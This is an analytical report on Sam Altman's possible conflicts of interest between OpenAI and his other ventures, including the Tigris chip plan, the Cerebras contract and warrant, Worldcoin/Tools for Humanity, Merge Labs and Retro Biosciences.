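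This detail is the most damaging to Altman in the reports, because investors who wanted a stake in OpenAI were hearing about his other companies from the man who ran it. There is no evidence that he used OpenAI's money as Guth used Loft's, but he drew on relationships that OpenAI's success had created. A kinder interpretation is that he had a project that would help OpenAI and saw no harm in telling some disappointed investors about it.

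A Delaware corporation can waive the corporate opportunity doctrine in advance for certain kinds of opportunity. In 2023 OpenAI ran its business through limited liability companies, whose contracts can also narrow the duties that managers owe. OpenAI has not published any such waiver for chips. Altman also sat on the board of the nonprofit, to which he owed a director's full duty of loyalty.

### Whose company Tigris would have been

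All of this depends on who was going to own Tigris, and the evidence is mixed. Fortune's article treats it throughout as Altman's venture and a new company separate from OpenAI. OpenAI declined to comment, though it could have ended much of the speculation by saying the project was its own. Data Center Dynamics wrote at the time that OpenAI's intended role was unclear.

By February 2024 the plan looked more like an OpenAI project. The Journal described a partnership in which OpenAI, investors, chip makers and power companies would pay for new factories. Established chip makers would run them, and OpenAI would be a large customer. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company itself had held productive discussions about the supply of chips, energy and data centres. But the plan for factories may have differed from what Altman was offering investors the previous October, and the board dismissed him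 in between. He might have intended Tigris for OpenAI all along or moved it there after the board objected. He might also not have decided, which is common at such an early stage.

It is just as unclear what the board knew. Fortune reported that Altman's side ventures had "added complexity to an already strained relationship" with the directors. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the directors who dismissed Altman. Bloomberg reported that week, citing an unnamed person, that Sutskever and his allies on the board disliked Altman's raising money on OpenAI's name and worried that the new businesses might not share OpenAI's governance structure. So at least some directors had heard about the fundraising by the time they dismissed him. These reports do not establish whether Altman had told them himself before he travelled, or whether they knew the likely size and ownership of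 the company.

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the board had dismissed Altman over a breakdown in communication with him, not over "malfeasance" or anything related to OpenAI's financial or business practices. Lightcap's account counts against the idea that the directors fired Altman for trying to take a corporate opportunity. It doesn't rule out that they were annoyed at hearing about Tigris late, which would also be a breakdown in communication.

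OpenAI went on to design its own chips. In November 2023, the month it dismissed Altman, the company hired a former leader of Google's Tensor Processing Unit programme as head of hardware, Data Center Dynamics reported. In October 2025, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed processors, starting in the second half of 2026.

This later work strengthens the legal argument about 2023 by showing that OpenAI wanted to enter the AI chip business and could do so with a partner to share the engineering. If Altman had built Tigris for himself, he would have had trouble arguing that OpenAI had no use for it. But the argument is nearly moot, because he didn't build it and OpenAI got the chip programme. There is no sign that Altman owns any part of the programme, except through his small indirect interest in OpenAI. An officer who considers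 taking an opportunity but leaves it with the corporation has taken nothing that a court could make him give back. At most, Altman may have failed to tell the board promptly about a plan that he ought to have put to it.

### What OpenAI bought from Cerebras

OpenAI never bought chips from Rain, and Tigris never had any to sell. Cerebras does supply OpenAI, under one of the largest contracts OpenAI has given to a company in Altman's portfolio.

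Chip makers normally print many processors on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras makes a single processor from each wafer. Its current chip is 58 times the size of Nvidia's B200, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (Cerebras, 2026).

The chip's size matters because a chatbot produces its answer one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the processor has to read a large part of the model from memory. A GPU keeps most of the model in separate memory chips next to the processor, and reading from them takes longer than the arithmetic. Cerebras puts 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself, which by the company's figures can be read 2,625 times as fast as a B200 package reads its own memory. The company claims that its systems answer up to 15 times as fast as leading GPU systems when running open-source models.

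The chip's weakness is its small memory of 44 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need 1,000 gigabytes, or about 23 of these chips, just to store it. Cerebras's hardware therefore makes most sense for customers who will pay extra for speed, such as programmers waiting for an AI tool to write code. OpenAI runs a coding product, Codex-Spark, on Cerebras chips.

OpenAI (2026) gave speed as its main reason when it announced the contract on 14 January 2026, saying that people use AI more when it responds in real time. It also said it wanted a "resilient portfolio" of systems suited to different work. These reasons are sensible, and having a second supplier also gives a buyer more bargaining power with a dominant one, even if the buyer still gets most of its chips from the dominant supplier.

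OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of computing capacity (data centres measure capacity by the power they use), in stages through 2028. *OpenAI signs deal, worth $10B, for compute from Cerebras*, a news report from that week, gave the same value that Musk's lawyer used at the trial, but Cerebras puts it at more than $20 billion in its prospectus. OpenAI can buy more capacity, up to 2 gigawatts in total, by the end of 2030.

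Even the lower figure is about twenty times Cerebras's 2025 revenue of $510 million. Cerebras had filed for a stock market listing in 2024 and then withdrawn, and investors had worried that too much of its revenue came from Abu Dhabi, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026). Cerebras could now show them contracts with OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

Cerebras's other investors and customers are some evidence that OpenAI had picked a serious supplier. Funds affiliated with Fidelity, the asset manager, put $700 million into Cerebras in the autumn of 2025, before OpenAI signed. In March 2026 AWS signed a preliminary but binding agreement to install Cerebras's chips in its data centres. AWS's decision is less independent evidence than Fidelity's, because AWS had signed a $38 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing a few months earlier. But AWS has many engineers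 who could have recognised bad chips.

### OpenAI's own share of the gain

OpenAI got a large financial return for its public association with Cerebras. The two companies signed their agreement in December 2025, and Cerebras gave OpenAI a warrant to buy 33.4 million of its shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion, which Cerebras can repay in cash or in computing.

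OpenAI can't exercise the whole warrant at once. The shares become available in stages, shown here at the price at which Cerebras first sold shares to the public, $185:

| Condition | Shares | Value at $185 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI makes the $1 billion loan (January 2026) | 4.5 million | $0.8 billion |
| Cerebras's market value averages more than $40 billion over 30 days, or OpenAI makes certain payments | 5.6 million | $1.0 billion |
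| Cerebras delivers computing capacity, including the optional extra | 23.4 million | $4.3 billion |

About 30% of the shares thus depend on the loan, the share price or early payments, and OpenAI can receive them long before it spends $20 billion. Weinberg estimated in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that the windfall could eventually exceed $5 billion.

The warrant makes the Cerebras contract a much better deal for OpenAI than its agreement with Helion appears to be. The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI* estimates that OpenAI could receive up to 11% of Cerebras. If Helion gave OpenAI no such right, OpenAI's directors could reasonably ask why the company received a right to shares in Cerebras, of which Altman owned very little, but not in Helion, of which he owned nearly a third.

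Warrants also have drawbacks. They give OpenAI a reason to keep buying from Cerebras even if a better chip comes along, because it gets fewer shares if it orders less. They also dilute existing shareholders, including Altman.

### A small stake that grew tenfold

Altman first invested in Cerebras in 2017, according to Business Insider reporting relayed in *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO* (Fahrutdinov, 2026). Court documents showed that he had 89,373 shares at the end of 2025. A trial exhibit valued them at $3.2 million, less than 0.1% of his fortune of about $4 billion.

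That figure doesn't include any gain from OpenAI's contract. The exhibit almost certainly used the $36.23 share price from Cerebras's funding round of autumn 2025, since 89,373 shares at that price come to $3.2 million. OpenAI signed the contract on 24 December, a week before the valuation date, but the companies did not announce it until January. The later prices better reflect what the shares became worth.

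| Date | Price per share | Value of Altman's 89,373 shares |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025, private round | $36.23 | $3.2 million |
| January–February 2026, private round | $89.02 | $8.0 million |
| 13 May 2026, price of the public offering | $185 | $16.5 million |
| 14 May 2026, first trade | $350 | $31.3 million |

The shares finished their first day about 68% above the offering price, giving Cerebras a market value of roughly $67 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Cerebras CEO Is Worth $3.2 Billion After Year’s Largest IPO* (2026). At the closing price, Altman's stake was worth about $28 million. The shares rose about 17% on 13 November after Cerebras raised its sales forecast and reported an unexpected profit, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026). As with Oklo, Altman would not have to report a sale,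 and he may no longer own the shares.

OpenAI's contract surely explains part of the rise, since Cerebras had $510 million in revenue and had just gained an order worth many times that. It can't explain all of it, because demand for AI chips was growing quickly, AWS had signed too, and investors had few other newly listed AI companies to buy.

At the offering price, Altman's shares were worth $13 million more than at the end of 2025, a gain equal to about 0.3% of his $4 billion fortune. His incentive to have OpenAI overpay was even smaller. He owned about 0.04% of Cerebras after the offering, so if OpenAI had overpaid by $1 billion, his shares would have risen in value by about $400,000. The same overpayment to Helion would have gained him about $310 million. It is hard to believe that anyone in his position would have distorted a $20 billion contract for the sake of the Cerebras shares.

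### Why a small stake still needs disclosure

Even so, OpenAI's directors needed to know about the stake before they approved the contract. They could not have judged it harmless without knowing how many shares Altman had. A stake worth $3 million when a board approves a deal can be worth $30 million five months later, largely because of the deal. $13 million is small beside Altman's fortune but about 200 times his annual pay from OpenAI, so it would seem more likely to influence him if a director looked only at his pay.

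Securities law would probably not have required anyone to disclose Altman's stake in Cerebras. He was not one of the insiders whose dealings Cerebras had to describe, and his stake was far below the 10% threshold in Item 404 that will apply to OpenAI's own filing. Disclosure therefore depends on OpenAI's internal policy. OpenAI has no reason to copy the 10% threshold there, because it is meant to spare public investors trivial details.

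Altman's shares in Cerebras were publicly known by the time of the contract. *OpenAI signs deal, worth $10B, for compute from Cerebras* mentioned in January 2026 that he was an investor, although OpenAI's announcement did not. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s cozy partner Cerebras is on track for a blockbuster IPO* said his stake was too small for Cerebras to disclose in its SEC filings, though the company quoted him in its S-1. He also praised the chips in a promotional video for the offering, according to Fahrutdinov.

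OpenAI had its own reason to want the offering to succeed, because its warrant was worth hundreds of times as much as Altman's shares. His appearance in the video was therefore easy to justify as part of his job. But people deciding whether to buy shares would want to know that Altman, who was recommending the company as a customer, also owned some, and one sentence under the quotation would have told them.

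OpenAI has not publicly explained how it approved the contract. In the announcement, it quoted another executive, Sachin Katti, instead of Altman, which is consistent with a recusal but does not prove one. Reuters reported that Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about the Cerebras deal at the trial. Altman said of such deals in general that he had disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. If he did so here, independent directors would have had little trouble approving the contract, given the warrant and the size of his stake. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also held Cerebras shares, so the directors would have needed someone other than him and Altman to negotiate it.

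OpenAI once considered buying Cerebras. Emails that came out in the litigation show that the idea dates to about 2017, the year Altman first invested in the company. Musk was a director of OpenAI at the time, and his lawyers claim that he did not know about all of the OpenAI executives' personal investments in Cerebras, TechCrunch reported.

Altman's stake may have been tiny then too, but an acquisition would have affected it more directly than a supply contract does, because OpenAI would have set the price of his shares. If he already owned them when the talks began, he should have told every director who took part. If he bought them after learning that OpenAI might make an offer, he should have asked the board first. The published accounts do not give the order of events, and OpenAI never made the purchase. Altman says he fully disclosed his conflicts, and Musk, who was suing him, had an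 interest in saying otherwise. A dated disclosure form or a line in the board's 2017 minutes would show which of them is right.

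## Worldcoin and its developer, Tools for Humanity

Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity in 2019. The company sells a way to tell people from machines online, a task that gets harder as AI improves. It has no publicly known contract with OpenAI, but critics see a conflict of interest because Altman stands to profit from a problem that OpenAI's products make worse.

### From an eye scan to a World ID

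Altman started the project, then called Worldcoin, with Max Novendstern. In 2020 they brought in Alex Blania, a physics doctoral student who became chief executive. Schwartz (2024), in *The crypto token for Sam Altman’s eyeball-scanning startup Worldcoin*, describes the original aim as verifying that people are real and building a way to pay them a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. To prevent people from collecting twice, the founders needed to check that each claimant was human and had not signed up before. They settled on the Orb, a metal ball the size of a cantaloupe that photographs people's irises.

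The company explains the process in Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026) and in a statement quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. It has four steps:

1. The Orb photographs the person's face and eyes and turns the pattern of the irises into a long number, the iris code.
2. Three outside organisations each receive an encrypted part of the code, and together they check whether it matches anyone already enrolled.
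3. If it matches nobody, the person gets a World ID, a digital credential that shows its holder is a unique human.
4. The Orb sends an encrypted copy of the data to the person's phone and deletes its own.

The second step relies on multi-party computation, a way of calculating with a secret that no one party holds in full. To share the number 9 among three parties, for example, one could pick 512 and −340 at random and make the third piece −163, so the three add up to 9. No party can work out the 9 from its piece, but each can do sums with its piece, and the three results add up to the right answer.

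The check has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, about 18 million people by Tools for Humanity's count. If one comparison in a billion gave a false match, the system would wrongly turn away almost 2% of newcomers. Irises work better than faces for this check because they vary more from person to person.

Tools for Humanity says it keeps none of this data. Somebody must still keep the pieces of each code, or the system could not recognise someone returning for a second ID. The company regards the pieces as anonymous.

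The project changed its name to World in October 2024, but its token is still called Worldcoin, or WLD. A nonprofit foundation acts as steward of the technology, and the organisers say it has no owners or shareholders, according to Fortune (2023). Tools for Humanity, a for-profit company, develops the Orb and the software. Since the renaming it has described itself as a "contributor" to World, but this doesn't change what Altman gains if the company does well.

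### Altman's role, shares and tokens

Altman chairs Tools for Humanity. Ithildin's *Tools for Humanity Corporation*, an unsigned dossier, cites SEC filings from 2022 and 2024 that list him as chairman. The News International's *OpenAI wants to create biometric social network to kill X’s bot problem* (2026), which reprints part of a Forbes article, still gave him that title in January 2026. *Sam Altman’s role ‘not expected to change’ at eyeball-scanning crypto startup Worldcoin* (Schwartz, 2023) cites a person close to the company as saying that Altman had no day-to-day role but advised on product design, joined staff meetings and appeared at public events.

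The size of Altman's shareholding in Tools for Humanity is unknown, and the company is not in the trial exhibit of his holdings. Investors have valued the company at $2.5 billion, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*.

Altman may also have Worldcoin tokens. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023) reported that the project capped the supply at 10 billion WLD for 15 years. It set aside 75% for the community, 13.5% for investors in Tools for Humanity, 9.8% for the initial development team and 1.7% as a reserve. The insiders' share, including the reserve, was 25%, up from 20% in an earlier plan. When the token launched in July 2023, the company declined to tell Weiss how much of it Altman had received (*Sam Altman's Worldcoin token nears $350 million market cap*, 2023).

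The launch probably hadn't yet made Altman any money, though Weiss's article suggested that it might have brought him "even more cash". At most 143 million tokens could circulate at first, of which 43 million were for users and 100 million were on loan to trading firms. Insiders' 2.5 billion tokens could reach the market only later.

If Altman had received a tenth of the development team's 980 million tokens, a fraction made up for illustration, they would have been worth about $890 million at the $9.11 that WLD reached in February 2024 and $58 million at the June 2026 price of $0.59. The market value and price in *Sam Altman's Worldcoin eyeing partnerships with PayPal and OpenAI* (Rowe, 2024) imply that only about 190 million tokens were circulating in April 2024, so he could hardly have sold 98 million near the peak. OpenAI's directors would need to know how many tokens he actually holds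 to judge how much the conflict matters, and a list of his shareholdings might leave out tokens.

### A conflict without a contract

World argues that verifying people becomes more urgent as AI companies release agents and work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). OpenAI's stated purpose is to build AGI. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the bots and deepfakes World is meant to guard against include some made with OpenAI's tools.

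Elizabeth Renieris, a privacy expert at Oxford, told Schwartz in 2023 that "one Altman entity manufactures a problem, and the other sells a solution". Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, made the narrower point in Benzinga's *Sam Altman Builds AI Trust Problems and Solutions at Once* (2026) that people will distrust the solution if the same person plays a key role in developing both it and the problem. That distrust would mostly be a problem for World, which needs people to trust it before they agree to be scanned by an Orb.

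Trevor Traina, chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, told Benzinga that the arrangement is "the absolute opposite" of a conflict. In his view, Altman saw that AI would cause identity problems and helped build a solution, which any company can use because the protocol is open.

The dates support the first part of this, since Altman co-founded the company three years before ChatGPT came out, and Worldcoin began presenting itself as a defence against bots only later. But an open protocol can still make its developers rich. Insiders were allotted a quarter of the tokens, and in June 2026 Tools for Humanity announced that it would charge apps for verifying their users.

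A conflict of interest requires a decision that Altman's stake could sway, whether or not OpenAI has favoured World. A shared market is not enough by itself. Suppose the head of a brewery owns shares in a maker of headache tablets. More drinking sells more tablets, but he would want to sell beer anyway, so the shares hardly affect how he runs the brewery. They would start to matter if his chemists developed a beer that didn't cause hangovers, because selling it could reduce the value of his shares.

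OpenAI can choose whether to put hidden marks in its text, images and video so that others can recognise them, and whether to make its agents identify themselves to every website they visit. Either measure would make it easier to tell machines from people, which would reduce the need for a World ID. Marks can fail or annoy customers, so OpenAI could have good reasons to do little about them, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether those reasons or Altman's interest in World explained the decision. There is no public evidence that his interest has influenced any such choice.

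OpenAI's commercial interest and World's interest both favour releasing a better model. The conflict, if there is one, is with the charity that controls OpenAI, whose mission could call for a delay. Altman's small interest in OpenAI makes this worse. If he owned 10% of Tools for Humanity and an indirect 0.01% of OpenAI, he would gain $250 million from a doubling of Tools for Humanity's value, about three times what he would gain from a doubling of OpenAI's. Both percentages are invented, but they show how Tools for Humanity could matter more to his wealth than OpenAI does, even though it is worth a fraction of a percent as much.

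One OpenAI decision would probably change World's market very little, because Google, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories also make models that can pass for people. A fraudster who wants to avoid OpenAI's marks on AI output can use a model that doesn't add them. This is the best argument that the conflict is mild. It would be weaker if other companies followed OpenAI in marking, or refusing to mark, what their models produce.

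The ordinary safeguards don't fit this kind of conflict well, because Altman can't recuse himself from improving OpenAI's models as he can from a contract with Helion. OpenAI's board could take over the narrower decisions about marking and identification, or ask him to give up his interest in World.

### WLD's price and OpenAI's news

The price of Worldcoin's token, WLD, has changed sharply after news about OpenAI at least twice. The published figures compare prices before and after the news but don't adjust for changes in the rest of the cryptocurrency market, so they can't show how much of each change the news caused.

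Schwartz reported that WLD fell almost 10%, to below $2, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. It then rose almost 40% as the board considered taking him back, and was around $2.40 on 21 November. Traders were reacting to Altman's position, not to any change in AI's ability to imitate people. One wrote on Worldcoin's Discord server that "Sam Altman and OpenAI" were the only reason to trade the token. Altman's job at OpenAI therefore raised the value of WLD, which he may have held himself.

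WLD's larger move came in February 2024, when it rose from $2.50 on 11 February to $9.11 on 23 February, more than doubling in the last week of that period. OpenAI unveiled Sora, which generates video from written descriptions, on 15 February, after the rise had begun. Schwartz thought excitement about AI was the most likely explanation for the rise. Nvidia also reported strong results that month, other AI-themed tokens rose, and World's app had become the most downloaded in Spain.

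WLD jumped again in January 2026 on a report that OpenAI might use the Orb for a social network. Biometric Update was sceptical, noting that World had long planned its own social component. This episode bears most directly on Altman's conflict of interest, because the report concerned something OpenAI could choose to do for World.

WLD's price has fallen over the longer run despite progress in AI. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman's WLD Extends Rally After Eightco Reveals 8.4% Stake* put it at $0.59 in June 2026, even after a 19% rise in a day. That was 94% below its peak in February 2024. The fall in price overstates the project's decline, because many more tokens had come into circulation. Eightco, a listed company, had disclosed that its 283 million WLD made up 8.4% of the circulating supply, which implies a total of about 3.4 billion tokens, worth about $2 billion. The tokens in circulation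 in April 2024 were worth $942 million.

The business has also disappointed. Tools for Humanity hoped to verify a billion people after its 2023 launch but had reached almost 18 million by April 2026, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing Business Insider. It cut jobs that June, and BeInCrypto's *Worldcoin Parent Reportedly Cuts Jobs as Two Altman Ventures Diverge* noted that it had yet to show how the Orb would produce steady revenue. Three years of rapid progress in AI did little for World, which is evidence against the claim that OpenAI's success has already enriched it. People may dislike having their eyes scanned, whatever they think of bots. But Altman's incentive depends on what he expects World to be worth, and he may still expect it to be worth a great deal.

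### Talks, reports and shared investors

Altman has a management role at both OpenAI and Tools for Humanity, and no other shared staff are publicly known. He and Blania also co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company in which OpenAI has invested.

Khosla Ventures backed both OpenAI and Tools for Humanity, and Eightco disclosed about $90 million of indirect OpenAI equity alongside its WLD. An investor with money in both has less reason to object if OpenAI favours World. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman invested in Worldcoin and sat on OpenAI's board until early 2023, so for some years at least one director besides Altman would have had an interest in any deal between the two companies.

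Blania told Bloomberg in April 2024 that the companies had nothing ready to announce but that there were "some natural things in how we might and will work together," according to Rowe. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Rowe's request for comment. "Will" suggests more than idle talk, but Blania was describing the hopes of the smaller company, which had the most to gain from being linked with OpenAI. The companies did not publicly announce a partnership afterward.

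OpenAI's plan for a social network is unconfirmed. On 28 January 2026 Forbes reported, citing anonymous sources, that a team of fewer than ten at OpenAI was developing a network for real people only. The team had reportedly considered requiring "proof of personhood" through the Orb or Apple's Face ID. OpenAI declined to comment, according to HODL FM. The Block's *OpenAI social network could tap World's eyeball-scanning Orbs* (2026) says that World did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Neither company is known to have denied the story.

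Face ID would be an alternative for some purposes, because hundreds of millions of people already have it on their phones. But it shows only that the phone's usual owner is present. It can't check whether that person has a second account on another phone, which is the service World offers. A team that wanted one account per person could therefore have had a sound reason to consider the Orb, regardless of who chaired the company that makes it.

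OpenAI's existing identity checks count in Altman's favour because they use ordinary documents, although OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to give World the business. ChatGPT has asked some users for a government document and a live selfie, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese article from June 2026 that does not mention World. Since April 2025 OpenAI has also required documents from organisations that want to use its most advanced models through its programming interface, and one person's document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. That limit exists to stop people from registering repeatedly, which World ID was also designed to prevent.

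The choice is only limited evidence that Altman isn't using OpenAI to rescue World, because OpenAI may need both a person's name and age, and a World ID shows neither. Still, if he were set on doing so, he could at least have had OpenAI accept World ID as an option.

### What a tie would bring to OpenAI

If OpenAI adopted World ID, it would inherit some of World's problems with privacy regulators. Spain and Portugal ordered temporary halts to the scans, and authorities in Hong Kong, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand have also acted against the project. South Korea fined it 1.1 billion won, about $830,000. Tools for Humanity says it stores no personal or biometric data.

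The halts would be a bigger problem for OpenAI than the fines, which it could easily afford. A social network that admitted only people with a World ID could not take new members in a country that had halted Orb scans. Regulators in Brazil and the Philippines also objected to paying people for scans, because someone who needs the money may not consent freely. They could raise a similar objection if OpenAI required a scan to use a popular product.

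Blania told Bloomberg in 2024 that regulators were giving Worldcoin unusual attention "just because of Sam", according to PYMNTS's *Worldcoin Explores Partnership With OpenAI Amid Regulatory Pressure*. A contract with OpenAI would presumably attract more scrutiny. At a privacy conference in 2025, Altman responded to such worries by saying that people need time to get comfortable with new technology (IAPP, 2025). Because Altman chairs Tools for Humanity and has already defended the project, OpenAI would want someone else to assess the risk.

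Neither company has announced a contract with the other, but World's newer products bring it closer to OpenAI's business. In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their identity to AI agents, according to *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026). *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools for banks, released in October 2026, that include checks on agents.

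OpenAI sells AI agents. If banks and shops start to demand proof that a person is behind each one, OpenAI will have to choose which credentials its agents carry, and its choice could bring World more users than the Orb has since 2023. That would be an ordinary supplier decision, which independent directors could make after comparing World with its rivals. If Altman applied his reason for leaving Helion's board, he would step down as chair of Tools for Humanity before OpenAI starts comparing credentials, though he would keep his shares and any tokens.

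## Merge Labs, Retro Biosciences and Stoke Space

Altman and Blania also founded Merge Labs with four others, and this time OpenAI invested. OpenAI had earlier designed proteins with Retro Biosciences, a longevity company that Altman funded. In 2025 Altman explored having OpenAI buy control of Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family's fund held shares. OpenAI's reasons for dealing with these three companies matter more than its reasons for buying chips and electricity, because it would have needed those under any chief executive and had no such obvious need for these companies.

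### Merge Labs

Merge is developing a brain-computer interface, a device that lets people control computers with their thoughts. The best-known company in the field is Musk's Neuralink, which uses a robot to implant electrodes in the brain. Electrodes detect only nearby neurons, and today's most ambitious implants go only a few millimetres deep. Deeper implants can damage tissue and leave scars that weaken the signal.

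Merge wants to use ultrasound instead, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Ultrasound reaches many centimetres into the brain and can still pick out details a tenth of a millimetre across. Merge also hopes to put proteins into neurons to make their activity much easier to detect with ultrasound. The company hasn't explained how it would get the proteins there. Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy, but no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. In its launch statement, quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Merge Labs*, Merge said its vision requires thinking "in decades rather than years".

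Merge raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). The investors included OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, the head of the video-game company Valve and an early donor to OpenAI. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman* put the company's valuation at roughly $850 million.

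Altman had been interested in the idea for years. He, Blania and Sandro Herbig, who knew each other through Tools for Humanity, questioned many brain scientists and concluded that no existing approach would work. The three scientific founders were already developing an approach of their own. Mikhail Shapiro had developed much of the early technology in his Caltech laboratory, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman had worked on ultrasound devices at Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit research group.

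In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Altman would co-found Merge but would neither invest in it nor run it day to day. Gao and Wang write in *Altman backs Merge Labs to take on Musk's Neuralink* that the newspaper expected up to $250 million to come from OpenAI's venture arm. Business Today reported that by April 2026 Altman was on Merge's board and held no equity in the company.

If Altman has no equity in Merge, he would gain nothing directly if OpenAI overpaid for its shares, which makes this a much milder conflict than Helion. But having no equity doesn't rule out an indirect interest, which he turned out to have in OpenAI. A full disclosure would cover any shares held by his husband or Hydrazine and any right to receive shares later. Merge's absence from the trial exhibit of Altman's holdings proves little, because the exhibit gave values for the end of 2025, two weeks before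 OpenAI announced its investment.

### OpenAI's reasons for backing Merge

OpenAI explained its investment in an announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). It argued that technology becomes more useful each time people get a more direct way to express what they want, and that brain-computer interfaces would offer a natural way to interact with AI. It also expected Merge to need AI to work out what a person intended, because brain signals are weak and noisy. The two companies would develop scientific models together.

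These are reasonable grounds for a small bet on a distant technology, but they don't explain why OpenAI chose Merge over its competitors, several of which already have devices in patients. Merge's best answer is that healthy people won't agree to brain surgery to use a chatbot, so competitors' implants will never suit them.

In the announcement, OpenAI named Altman as a co-founder of Merge "in a personal capacity". It did not disclose how much it had invested, what share of the company it received or who had approved the deal. At the trial, Altman said he leaves such deals to the boards of the companies involved, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported. He sits on both boards in this case, so a full recusal would require him to stay out of both boards' decisions on the deal.

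A company that invests in a start-up often places someone on its board to look after the investment. If Altman sits on Merge's board "in a personal capacity", he isn't there to do that for OpenAI, and he owes Merge a duty of loyalty as a director. The two companies will have to agree on what Merge pays for OpenAI's models, who owns the models they develop together and whether OpenAI may train on recordings of people's brains. Altman's reason for leaving Helion's board therefore applies to Merge too, even if he has no shares in it.

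Merge raises the same question of corporate opportunity as Tigris, the proposed chip company. OpenAI calls brain-computer interfaces "an important new frontier", so its directors could fairly ask why its chief executive was helping to start such a company outside OpenAI. In Altman's favour, OpenAI got to invest in the first big round and avoided paying alone for research that may take decades. If he kept no shares, he also has no profit that OpenAI could claim.

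### How a partnership raises a start-up's price

As with Helion, founders and early investors can gain from a deal like this without selling anything, because the new price also applies to the shares they already own. If Merge's $850 million valuation included the $252 million of new money, the new investors bought about 30% of the company. The remaining 70%, which presumably belonged mostly to founders and staff, would then have been worth almost $600 million on paper, although Merge had no product.

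A well-known partner such as OpenAI can raise the price of a startup's shares in its next funding round. The partner may bring revenue, as OpenAI did for Cerebras, or supply something that competitors can't get, such as a custom AI model. Investors may also assume that the partner's experts examined the startup and liked it. That assumption can raise the price even when the partner pays nothing, but a conflict of interest weakens this effect the most.

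Suppose a start-up has a 10% chance of being worth $10 billion and will otherwise fail, so it is worth about $1 billion today. Investors believe that OpenAI picks 40% of the companies that will succeed and 20% of those that will fail. Out of 1,000 such start-ups, it would pick 40 of the 100 that will succeed and 180 of the 900 that will fail. A start-up that OpenAI picks therefore has an 18% chance of succeeding (40 in 220), and investors will value it at about $1.8 billion. An early backer who owns 20% gains about $160 million on paper.

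Now suppose OpenAI would have picked the start-up regardless of its prospects, because its chief executive owned shares in it. Investors then can't learn anything about those prospects from the choice, and the start-up is still worth $1 billion. Investors who know about his shares can allow for this, but those who don't will overpay by $800 million. Disclosure therefore protects the start-up's next investors as well as OpenAI.

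An early backer can borrow against a paper gain before he sells. If he holds the shares through a fund, he can show the gain to outside investors when he asks them for more money. The gain can vanish if the start-up fails, but by then he may have spent the loan or raised the next fund.

The House Oversight Committee (2026) is investigating whether people use nonprofits' money to "artificially inflate valuations" of companies in which an executive has an interest. If a company's valuation rises because a partner brings revenue or useful technology, the increase is justified, even if it makes the partner's chief executive richer. The increase is artificial if the partner brings neither and investors misread why the partner got involved.

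### Retro Biosciences and the protein model

Joe Betts-LaCroix founded Retro in 2021 with $180 million from Altman. The company aims to lengthen healthy life, partly by making old cells behave like young ones, and had more than 60 scientists by 2025, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Partners with Retro Biosciences to Engineer Stem Cell Proteins with AI*. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI gave Retro research help but no money.

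The two companies worked on the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, which can then become almost any type of cell. Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for this discovery. With the natural proteins, typically fewer than one cell in a thousand converts, and the process can take three weeks or more.

Improving them by trial and error is hard because they have so many possible versions. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid. Two of the four, SOX2 and KLF4, are 317 and 513 amino acids long, so there are 20^830, or about 10^1,080, possible versions of the pair. Laboratories usually change a few amino acids at a time and test the results, which leaves nearly all of these versions untested.

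OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (August 2025) describes how the company built GPT-4b micro. OpenAI took a small version of GPT-4o, one of its general language models, and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences. It added information to many of the sequences, such as written descriptions, related proteins from other species and proteins they interact with. Scientists could then ask the model for a sequence with particular properties, and Retro tested its suggestions in human skin and connective-tissue cells.

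More than 30% of the model's suggested versions of SOX2 were better than the natural protein at switching on stem cell markers, and these differed from it by more than 100 amino acids on average. In a typical screen, fewer than 10% of candidates succeed. For KLF4, the success rate was close to 50%, whereas experts changing one amino acid at a time had earlier found one improvement in 19 attempts. These success rates are the most impressive part of the work because the model made large changes that people would hardly have tried.

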